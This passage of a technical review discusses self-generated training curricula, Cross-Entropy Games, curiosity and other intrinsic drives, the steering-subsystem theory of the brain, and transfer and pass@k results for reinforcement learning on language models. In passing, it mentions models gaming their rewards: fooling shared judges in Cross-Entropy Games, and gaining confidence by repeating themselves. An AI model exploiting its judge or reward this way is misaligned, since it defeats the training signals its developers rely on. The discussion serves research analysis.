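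A third problem is that the proposer may drift away from tasks of the right difficulty. Yu and colleagues describe proposers that return to the kinds of problems the solver has already mastered, so the solver has a high success rate but learns very little. Stored tasks from early rounds also become too easy. In Kwan and colleagues' experiments, a Challenger that didn't train along with the Solver produced no lasting improvement after the first round.

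SPADE provides the most detailed evidence about drift. Liu and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model with parts of the system removed. Without human documents, or without a memory of earlier worlds, performance peaked after about 111 steps. With a fixed set of worlds from GPT-5.5, it peaked after about 175 steps. When the designer had no memory and didn't learn, the model's best score was 40.5, down from 50.2 before any of this training, so practising on its own worlds had made it worse.

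The full version was still doing well late in the run, when about a third of its capacity for new worlds went to ones the model won between 20% and 80% of the time. The worlds had also become better practice. Early on, 25% of the physics worlds gave away the necessary formula in the opening text, but by the end only 5% did.

These results suggest that better design can remove, or at least delay, the early plateaus. They are much weaker evidence about whether there is a later plateau that nobody can remove. Liu and colleagues didn't train any model long enough to find out when the limit on what it can express in code would stop its progress.

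### Cross-Entropy Games

All of these proposers choose tasks mainly by difficulty, so they can still choose useless ones, such as the worlds of prime-numbered doors. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes building general capabilities automatically as an open problem and proposes a rule for choosing the next task by what else it teaches.

Ideally, they would find the sequence of tasks that best prepares a model for tasks it has never seen. They admit that this goal is not well defined, because nobody can say how likely each unseen task is ($D$ is missing again). They instead look for a sequence that keeps teaching the model relevant new skills without damaging old ones, and argue that any sequence that meets the first goal would also meet this one.

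The tasks are Cross-Entropy Games. The model writes some text, and a language model acting as judge supplies the score by measuring how probable it finds certain pieces of text. For a text $x$ that follows a text $y$, the judge's surprise is

$$\text{xent}(x\mid y)=-\log P(x\mid y)$$

and a game's rewards are sums and differences of such terms. In one game, the player sees an article and has to write a short passage that makes the article as unsurprising as possible to the judge. If the article costs the judge 900 bits without help and 700 bits after the passage, the passage has saved 200 bits. A rule against copying the article's words turns this into practice at summarising.

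Ordinary pretraining is also a Cross-Entropy Game, in which the model makes no moves and is trained only to assign high probability to real text. Even chess can be made into one by having the judge compare the probabilities of "white is winning" and "black is winning", provided that the judge has enough knowledge of chess.

A model can often recognise a good answer that it couldn't have written, and the games use this ability. A judge's probabilities also provide a graded score, whereas a test of code usually returns only pass or fail.

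### The rule for choosing the next task

The rule depends on how much training on one game improves performance on another. Let $T_G(H)$, the transfer value, be the model's score on game $H$ after training on game $G$, minus its score on $H$ before. If the model has already trained on games $G_0$ to $G_{k-1}$, the value of a new game $H$ is

$$\mathcal{O}=\frac{qd+bp}{l}$$

with these terms:

- The quality $q=\left(\sum_{j<k}T_H(G_j)\right)^{1-\delta}$ measures how much training on the new game improves the model at the earlier ones.
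- The diversity $d=\left(T_H(H)\,/\sum_{j<k}T_{G_j}(H)\right)^{\delta}$ compares what the model would gain at the new game by training on it with what it has already gained there from the earlier games. It is high when the earlier games taught the model little about this one.
- The benchmark term $b=T_H(E)$ is the improvement on an outside test $E$.
- The pressure $p$ is a number, zero or more, that sets how much the outside test counts.
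- The length $l$ is the length of the game's code in tokens.

The diversity parameter $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between $q$ and $d$. Suppose that game A would improve the earlier games by 4 points in total and itself by 2, and that the earlier games have already improved it by 8. Game B would improve the earlier games by only 1 point and itself by 2, but the earlier games have improved it by just 0.5. The value of $qd$ is then:

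| Diversity parameter | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta=0$ | 4 | 1 |
| $\delta=0.5$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\delta=1$ | 0.25 | 4 |

If the two games are equally long and $p$ is zero, the rule chooses A at $\delta=0$ and B at the other two settings. The outside test can reverse the choice of B. At $\delta=0.5$ and $p=1$, if A also raises the benchmark score by 3 points and B doesn't change it, A wins 4 to 2. If A's code were three times as long as B's, B would win again.

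Hongler and colleagues claim that this is essentially the only possible formula, given some assumptions about what makes a rule sensible. They assume that the system picks one game at a time without planning ahead, and that a game's value is the sum of an internal and an external part, divided by the game's length. They also assume that the internal part depends only on transfer values and is the product of quality and diversity, so a game needs some of both. They consider only cases where the new game doesn't make the model worse at the old ones and the old ones don't make it worse at the new one.

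Three further requirements then determine most of the formula:

1. Recording two consecutive training games as one longer game should not change the value of any new game. The formula can therefore use only the sums of the transfer values.
2. Multiplying all of a game's scores by ten should not change its value, because methods such as GRPO adjust for the scale of the rewards. The diversity term must therefore be a ratio, in which the tens cancel.
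3. Two copies of a game in a row should be worth about twice as much as one. Doubling a game roughly doubles both the sum in $q$ and the ratio in $d$. If each term is a power of its sum or ratio, the two powers must add up to 1, which gives $1-\delta$ and $\delta$.

The derivation proves only that the formula follows from these choices, and another designer could reasonably make different ones. Under the first requirement, for example, a game that improves one earlier game by 10 points and nine others by nothing has the same quality as a game that improves all ten by 1 point each. Someone who wanted general competence might well prefer the second game.

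The rule is also hard to use. The sum at the bottom of $d$ is easy to calculate, since it equals the current model's score on the new game minus the original model's. But to calculate the other terms, the system has to train a copy of the model on each candidate game, then test that copy on all the earlier games. Another language model has to write the candidates, and Hongler and colleagues leave open how to train it to find good ones among an enormous number of possible games.

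They tested the rule only in a simulation with no language model or text. Each of 256 imaginary games used some mixture of 64 hidden skills, and training on a game improved the skills it used, with diminishing returns. The rule chose a game to train on at each of 2,048 steps, and the results are averages over 64 randomly generated worlds.

With $\delta$ at zero, the rule did slightly worse than choosing games at random, probably because it kept picking games that exercised skills earlier games had already covered. With a large enough $\delta$, it did much better than random choice, although it used only a small number of the 256 games. This is reasonable evidence that such a rule needs the diversity term. But in the simulation no game made a skill worse, all the games were the same length, and there was no outside benchmark. A simulated world with 64 skills also can't show whether a system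 would keep discovering new ones.

Hongler and colleagues postulate their larger claims without proof. One is that Cross-Entropy Games can reproduce, to any desired accuracy, what a model would learn from any other sequence of checkable tasks. They argue that a strong enough judge could evaluate those other tasks, which assumes that such a judge already exists. Another claim is that a capable enough system would keep finding relevant new skills without limit, even with $p$ at zero. In support, they say they know of no checkable text game that people can play and large language models can't learn. They also expect games with easily exploited judges to drop out, because cheating at one game shouldn't improve performance at others. That is plausible, but if many games share a judge, a trick that fools it in one may work in the rest.

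With $p$ at zero, the games connect to the outside world only through language models trained on human text. Any other connection comes from $E$, a benchmark that people have to choose, and they also have to decide how much it counts. If one developer used a medical exam as $E$ and another used a set of programming tasks, the same formula could select quite different games.

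## The view that a learner needs built-in drives

Children decide what to practise next without a benchmark, and some researchers conclude from this that a general learner needs built-in drives. In machine learning these are intrinsic rewards, which a learner computes from its own state, such as its surprise or its rate of learning, rather than from success at an outside task. One group seeks a single simple drive that would suit any learner in any world. Another argues from biology that evolution gave animals many specific drives, so developers may have to supply something similar.

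### Candidates for a single drive

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for being wrong about what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this reward:

$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the agent's observation, $a_t$ is its action, $\phi$ turns an observation into a list of numbers, and $f$ is a network that predicts the list for the next observation. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce the prediction error and adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase it. The agent therefore keeps moving from places where $f$ predicts well to places where $f$ predicts poorly.

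Learning progress rewards the fall in the error instead of the error itself:

$$r=e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}$$

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) explains that his first curious systems from 1990 rewarded prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991, he switched to rewarding the predictor's improvement.

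Compression progress applies the same idea to everything the agent remembers. If $L(h)$ is the number of bits that the agent needs to store its history $h$, the reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better way to compress that history:

$$r=L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that compresses many observations of falling apples. Schmidhuber thinks the drive to find such compressions also explains art, jokes and the "idiotic grin" he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle.

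Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position to control what happens. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions $A$ can carry about the state $S'$ that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

If each action's outcome is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. An agent that can step to any of four squares has $\log_2 4=2$ bits of empowerment. If it is trapped and every action leaves it in the same place, it has none.

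The last candidate is the curiosity reward with its sign reversed. An agent that minimises surprise receives a reward of $\log_2 p(x_{t+1})$, where $p(x_{t+1})$ is the probability it gave to its next observation, so it does best when it sees exactly what it expected. This idea comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who thinks it describes all living things.

### A noisy screen and a dark room

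Two standard cases show how such drives can go wrong. Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each showing a black or white dot at every step. A coin toss determines the colour on the first screen, so every predictor's error rate stays at 0.5. The second screen is in a dark room and always shows black, so the error rate soon drops to 0. The third has a pattern that the agent can partly learn, and the agent's error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over 10,000 steps.

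| Drive | Random screen | Dark room | Learnable screen | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 by the end | Random screen |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Learnable screen |
| Compression progress | 0 bits | 0 bits | About 1,190 bits | Learnable screen |
| Minimising surprise | −1 bit per dot | 0 | −0.88 bits per dot by the end | Dark room |

(The compression figure assumes that the agent has stored 10,000 dots from the learnable screen. Each takes 1 bit at an error of 0.5 and about 0.88 bits at 0.3.)

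Empowerment is zero on all three screens because the agent can only watch. If the agent had a remote control that reliably chose among 1,000 channels, its empowerment would be about 10 bits, much more than in an open room. But changing channels all day would teach it very little.

Researchers call the first case the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent earned a reward only when it reached the last room. The agent never got there without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the last room with enough training.

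Some remedies keep prediction error as the reward but change what the agent predicts. One is to train $\phi$ to keep only the information needed to work out which action the agent took. This should exclude a television on the far side of the room, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that it fails when the agent has the remote control. Another is to predict the output of a fixed random network for the current observation, so the agent doesn't have to predict the future. The 2021 paper's own remedy is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. On the random screen, a good estimate would be 0.5, which would leave a reward of 0.

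Learning progress deals with both hard cases in principle but is difficult to measure. To calculate compression progress exactly, an agent would have to test its compressor on its entire history after every change. Schmidhuber lists measuring it accurately with little computation as a problem for future work.

Measured progress can also be zero just before a breakthrough. The digits of $\pi$ look random to any simple statistical learner, although a short program generates all of them. An agent slowly searching for that program would make no measurable progress until it succeeded, and a drive based on recent progress would make it switch to something else before then. Mathematicians can similarly work on a problem for years without measurable progress.

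The standard objection to minimising surprise is that an animal that did so would stay in a dark, empty room. Friston replies that an animal is born expecting to be warm and fed, so a long stay in the room would surprise it. If it gives hunger a probability of 1%, being hungry carries 6.6 bits of surprise. This answers the objection, but the built-in expectations now act as specific drives, and someone has to choose them.

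Minimising surprise also works better in a world that becomes disorderly if left alone. Glen Berseth and colleagues trained agents this way on Tetris, where doing nothing soon fills the screen with blocks in unpredictable arrangements. The agents learned to clear rows without receiving the score.

### What curious agents have learned

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent rewarded only for prediction error could get well into the first level of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues then tested the same drive in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the games' scores only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because an agent can do well in many of the games just by learning to stay alive.

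Their curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when $\phi$ was trained, and in 70% when $\phi$ was a fixed random network. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern, so play becomes less predictable as the score rises. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. With more computing power, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the simulator.

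Random play is a low standard to beat, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. There is also good reason not to generalise from the successes, because, as Burda and colleagues point out, game designers deliberately arrange levels so that new things appear as a player improves. The games therefore already contained much of the curriculum, and the agents only had to follow it by seeking novelty. An office or a hospital offers plenty of novelty unrelated to doing the job well.

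Language-model developers now use related signals on a small scale. The epiplexity reward for Su and colleagues' text generator, for example, is a form of learning progress. In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The bonus favoured answers to which the model had assigned low probability and questions on which its estimates of future reward differed. They reported a gain of about 3 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

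Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2025) did the opposite, rewarding a model only for confidence in its own answers. On mathematics tests, it performed about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. But a model can also become confident by repeating itself or sticking to its answers, the language-model equivalent of sitting in a dark room. All of these models had already learned from human text, so the results don't show that a simple drive could produce general competence from scratch.

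### A curious agent with nothing to direct it

Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not determine what is worth learning. AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes makes this point in *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026. He imagines a curious system that studies Rule 110, a cellular automaton whose simple rule produces endlessly complicated patterns. The system could go on finding deeper patterns forever while ignoring the physical universe. Another might study the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people or technology.

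Byrnes thinks that a curiosity drive is probably necessary early in training, because a system that knows nothing has not yet learned that exploring is useful. Once the system knows enough about the world, it can seek out new information to achieve a goal, such as designing a better solar cell, and it no longer needs to find novelty rewarding in itself. He suspects that an early system would also need a drive to pay attention to the right things. Human newborns seem to have one, since their brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech.

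### Byrnes's two subsystems

In Asterisk, Marblestone sets out Byrnes's theory, on which he bases much of his own case for specific drives. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. It produces nothing useful at first, much like a neural network with random parameters, and learns throughout life.

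The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains fixed rules that evolution encoded in the genome and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Survival and reproduction would be poor rewards because they come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced intermediate rewards. For example, picking up sticks may be rewarding for a beaver, and following its parents may be rewarding for a young bird.

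The two subsystems even process sensory input separately. A mouse needs to run the first time it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is usually an attacking bird. The genome can't connect the mouse's visual cortex to its escape reflex, because the cortex learns from experience and which of its neurons will come to represent birds isn't fixed in advance. Instead, the superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual system, detects such shapes for the steering subsystem.

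This creates a problem for more complicated drives. Marblestone says he would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired. The steering subsystem produces that feeling, but it has no concept of a scientist.

### Thought assessors

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, using whatever concepts the learning subsystem has acquired. Marblestone explained this to Patel with the example of a spider:

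1. Something small and dark runs toward a person, and the steering subsystem makes the person flinch.
2. An assessor looks back at the activity in the learning subsystem just before the flinch and learns which neurons would have predicted it.
3. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to the assessor become stronger. Connections from irrelevant neurons become weaker.
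4. Later, somebody says "There's a spider on your back". The same neurons become active, and the assessor predicts a flinch although there is nothing to see.

The steering subsystem can then respond to the assessor's prediction with a reward or penalty, without having a concept of spiders. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict goosebumps, crying or laughter. An innate rule might make a baby laugh when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the child learns more about people, its laughter assessor could learn to recognise the same combination in a joke.

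The theory would also explain how a genome of about 3 gigabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain, could specify so much. Patel says that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. The assessors would extend each function to situations that never arose during evolution.

A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) shows how a simple innate signal might help a learner acquire more complex concepts. The system starts with a detector for one object making another move, and uses it to label hands. It can then learn to tell where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look toward hands. Gaze then provides a training signal for learning what other people are paying attention to.

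### How good the evidence is

Marblestone offers three main kinds of evidence. The first is the variety of cells in the mouse brain. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A learning subsystem can repeat the same few parts, whereas a collection of innate rules needs many special connections. But the same regions also control reflexes, hormones and body temperature, which would require special cells even if those regions never trained the learning subsystem. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows how all these cells connect or what they do.

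The second comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the memory, and these signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. This is good evidence that a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned and change them to suit the situation. It is much weaker evidence for hundreds of thought assessors in mammals, because the experiments tested one skill in one kind of animal.

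The third is that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to a different part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This fits many separate training signals better than one overall reward. But we can't infer from flies how many such signals humans have, or whether human intelligence depends on them.

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and expects testing it to require very large brain-mapping projects. Its main assumption, that the cortex learns from scratch, is also disputed. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, many computational neuroscientists would accept this assumption, but most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would not. If the psychologists are right that the cortex has built-in abilities, evolution supplied more than training signals, and copying the signals alone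 would not be enough.

Even if the theory is correct, general competence may not require most of the drives. Byrnes separates drives that a general intelligence needs from those that merely make people human. He tentatively puts curiosity and attention to people, language and technology in the first group. He puts social instincts such as guilt and sympathy in the second, partly because he has known sociopaths who lacked some of them and understood the world perfectly well.

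Byrnes also attributes intelligence mostly to the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with it, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. In *My AGI safety research*, he calls the cortex's learning algorithm the "secret sauce" and says that it is more powerful than today's language models and that nobody knows how it works. His theory therefore only partly supports Marblestone's hunch that the neglected ingredient is the training signal. A developer who reproduced every human drive but used a worse learning algorithm might still fail to build AGI.

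### Searching for the right reward

A developer who wanted to use specific drives would have to find out what they are. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes complains that the neuroscientists closest to AI study how the brain learns from its training signals but mostly ignore what those signals are. Mapping the brain might eventually identify them. A developer could also search for useful signals automatically, as evolution did.

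Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formulated this search as the optimal reward problem in 2009. An agent spends its life learning from an inner reward $r$, while an outer measure of fitness, $F$, evaluates how that life went. The problem is to find the inner reward that leads to the greatest fitness:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\left[F\big(h(r,e)\big)\right]$$

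Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $D$ is a distribution of environments, and $h(r,e)$ is the history of an agent that learned from $r$ in environment $e$.

The best inner reward need not be fitness, $F$, itself. In one simulation, fitness counted only the time that an animal wasn't hungry, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward found also rewarded the animal for not being thirsty. In another simulation, an animal lived among boxes that held food only in the second half of its life. The best reward there encouraged the animal to open boxes from the beginning, which an observer might have called play, so that it already had the skill when the food appeared.

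These extra rewards help because the agent is limited. An agent that could maximise $F$ perfectly would gain nothing from a different reward, and would work out for itself that it needed to drink. Schmidhuber gives a similar reason for building in curiosity. A universal learner with unlimited time would discover the value of exploring, but a real learner can avoid a huge amount of computation by starting with the drive.

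The search takes a lot of computation, since testing each candidate reward means training at least one agent from scratch. Testing ten thousand candidates, each on a model as large as the biggest K2-Horizon, would take about $4\times10^{29}$ operations. Researchers would have to search with much smaller agents and hope that the best reward for small agents also suited a large one.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) showed that a related search, for a learning rule instead of a reward, can work on a large scale. A second network takes an agent's experience as input and produces targets for the agent's choices and predictions. Some of those predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so how they are used depends on what the second network learns. The researchers adjusted that network by gradient descent so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

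A learning rule that a machine search discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed all existing hand-designed rules on those games. It also beat several leading methods on games not used in the search, and the discovered rules improved when the search used more varied environments. This is strong evidence that machines can design part of the learning process better than people. Because the rule determines what the agent should learn to predict, it also creates some of the agent's training signals.

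But the outer objective was still the score in games that people had chosen. In the optimal reward problem, someone must likewise supply both $F$ and $D$ before the search can begin. Evolution shows that $F$ can be very simple, and Marblestone points out that the outer loop needs no foresight at all. The argument then returns to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, except that the simple reward now shapes a learner's drives over many lifetimes and doesn't have to teach it directly. If a developer can't run a search on anything like evolution's scale, a more informative $F$ would help, such as performance on a wide range of useful tasks, but the developer would then have to choose those tasks, which built-in drives were supposed to make unnecessary.

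### Language models without drives

The most obvious objection is that language models became very capable without hunger, play, curiosity or company. Marblestone acknowledges that many AI researchers expect large language models to manage without a brain-like design. Byrnes replies that the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people. He argues that humans invented language, science and a world economy from nothing, whereas language models could not invent language without examples of it. He also thinks imitation leaves the models unable to work out things far beyond what people already know.

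That last claim is about imitation alone, so GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score doesn't refute it. But the score does suggest that developers can overcome some of imitation's limits by adding verifiers instead of drives.

His point about invention is stronger. Human text records what people with human drives found worth noticing. It contains a great deal about other people, food, money and tools, and very little about Rule 110. A model trained on it benefits from that selection without needing drives of its own. Drives could therefore have been essential for producing the first general intelligence, in humans, and still be unnecessary for a system that learns from human writing. They would matter more to a company such as Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to start without human data.

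The better remaining argument for drives is that they may make learning more efficient. People learn from far less data than language models do, and Marblestone suspects that the many training signals evolution built into the brain are part of the reason. Byrnes's unknown learning algorithm would explain the difference equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by training the same network on the same experience, with and without a set of specific drives, and comparing how much data each version needs to reach the same level of performance.

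## Whether skill spreads beyond the tasks trained on

A language model doesn't need drives of its own if practice on tasks with verifiers also makes it better at other work, an effect researchers call transfer. The companies betting on these tasks need a lot of transfer, especially to fields like politics, where a model can't practise by repeating its attempts.

### Training on mathematics alone

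*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics through further training. Most had not improved much at anything else. Because the models differed in size, data and design, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems.

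Some copies learned by imitation. A stronger model solved the problems, and the copies trained to reproduce its correct solutions. Another copy saw only the problems and trained on its own attempts with GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. These are the average scores on three groups of four tests, with the better of two imitation models at mathematics in the middle column:

| Tests | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
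|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods improved mathematics, but imitation cut the scores in the last row by more than half, probably because another model's solutions are full of phrasing and habits that the learner would rarely produce, so copying them changes its behaviour across all tasks. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has written itself, which changes its behaviour much less. The largest changes in probability were for words like "But" and "So", which direct an argument, while imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

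About two thirds of the gain in the second row comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation model reached 68.6 on the same test, so the original model may have known much of the material but failed to answer in the required form. Without that test, reinforcement learning still raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2. Practice in mathematics seems to have raised scores in science and programming by about 10 points.

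### Some fields teach more than others

Training on other fields may not spread its benefits as widely as training on mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), RLVR on mathematics improved every other field tested, with the largest gain in general reasoning, at 25.9 points. Training on the other fields either left mathematics scores unchanged or lowered them. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered them the most, by 4.0 points.

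*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that transfer varies sharply with the field a model trains on, and proposes choosing the next field by how much it should help the others. The method estimates this from gradients. If the parameter changes that improve programming would also improve logic, one training step helps both. This takes far less compute than Hongler and colleagues' rule, which trains a copy of the model on each candidate field, but it estimates only the effect of the next small step.

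The case for training on checkable tasks depends most on whether skill transfers from tasks with verifiers to open-ended ones, such as giving advice. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments on transfer in both directions. Models trained on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. But when a verifier supplied the reward, improvement on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever the prompts. The experiments used small models that gave single answers without long reasoning, so agents that work for hours might behave differently.

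### From one environment to another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Search engine | 14.9 | 5.9 |
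| Minecraft crafting | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Household tasks | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| Grid world | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. Training in the grid world lowered the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised a smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4, so any one of these pairs is a weak basis for a theory.

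Skill spread much better within an environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on only the easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues link the poor transfer between environments to differences in background knowledge, in what the agent observes and in how it acts. For example, the grid world is the only one of the five that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, so an agent trained there gets little practice working out what it can do.

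Defenders of the bet can fairly reply that results from one environment may not hold for thousands. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, in turn or mixed together, gave better overall results, and that agents trained in turn forgot little of what they had learned. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers tasks with images, reports that training on broad categories of single-step problems transferred, while narrow training could hurt. But transfer between games that took many turns remained sparse.

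*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) used automatically generated environments to measure how transfer changes with distance from the training tasks. Average scores rose by 0.56 on the training families of environments and by 0.63 on unseen families of the same general kind. They rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could explore. The trained model also gained 2.84 points on selected parts of an outside test of tool use. In a simulated shop that ran much longer than the training tasks, it averaged 3.4 times the original model's result, but each model had only five runs, and one of the original model's runs ended in bankruptcy.

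### From short tasks to long ones

Patel doubts that practice on office tasks carries over to founding a company. No experiment comes close to testing this, but smaller ones show what a model needs to handle longer tasks.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem much like the path-star task. The model reads a list of made-up facts and has to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right branch from a dead end. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to solve 98% of problems with lookaheads up to 256 when the training problems grew longer in stages, but it stalled at about 45% when it trained on the full range from the start.

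The stages had to be small. Increasing the lookahead by 64 at a time stalled progress at 128, while increases of 8 got the model to 256. Progress also slowed as training continued, and the researchers estimated a limit of 51 steps for a model with 410 million parameters and 235 for one with 2.8 billion. The skill carried over to ordinary language. Models trained in stages outscored models trained without them, using the same computing power, on 11 reasoning tests, by up to 14.3 points.

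This training was supervised, and the model practised every range of lengths on the way to 256. *KLong* (2026) applies a similar idea to very long programming and research tasks. Its developers first trained the model on demonstrations cut into pieces, then used reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. They report that the model also improved on other coding tasks. In both cases the developers could supply longer practice whenever the model was ready, but they can't do this for founding a company.

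### Pass@k

Even on the tasks it trains on, a model might only become more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. If so, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) limits what RLVR can achieve, and only better pretraining could raise that limit.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

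$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 attempts and 2 successes, pass@5 is about 78%. Researchers then average over all the problems in a test.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt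 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Both can happen at once. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model solves 50 of them in 20% of its attempts and the other 50 in 1%. Training then raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 30.0% |
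| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves nearly three times as many problems as it did before training, but with 256 attempts it solves little more than half as many. GRPO could produce this pattern because a group of eight attempts at a harder problem usually contains no success, so the model learns nothing from it. Training also rewards a method that suits the easier problems, and the model starts using that method on the harder ones, where it fails.

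Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

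They also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its scores no matter how many attempts it was allowed. This suggests that imitation can teach a model new methods, whereas RLVR selects among methods it already has. Huan and colleagues, however, found that imitation did the most damage to performance on other tasks, so developers may have to accept some forgetting to teach a model something new.

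### What the training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens accounted for the improvement from RLVR, which had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% on its own.

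The training may have done more than the 4% figure suggests, because the answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 borrowed decisions per answer. A chess player who received a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would also win many more games because of the skill in that advice.

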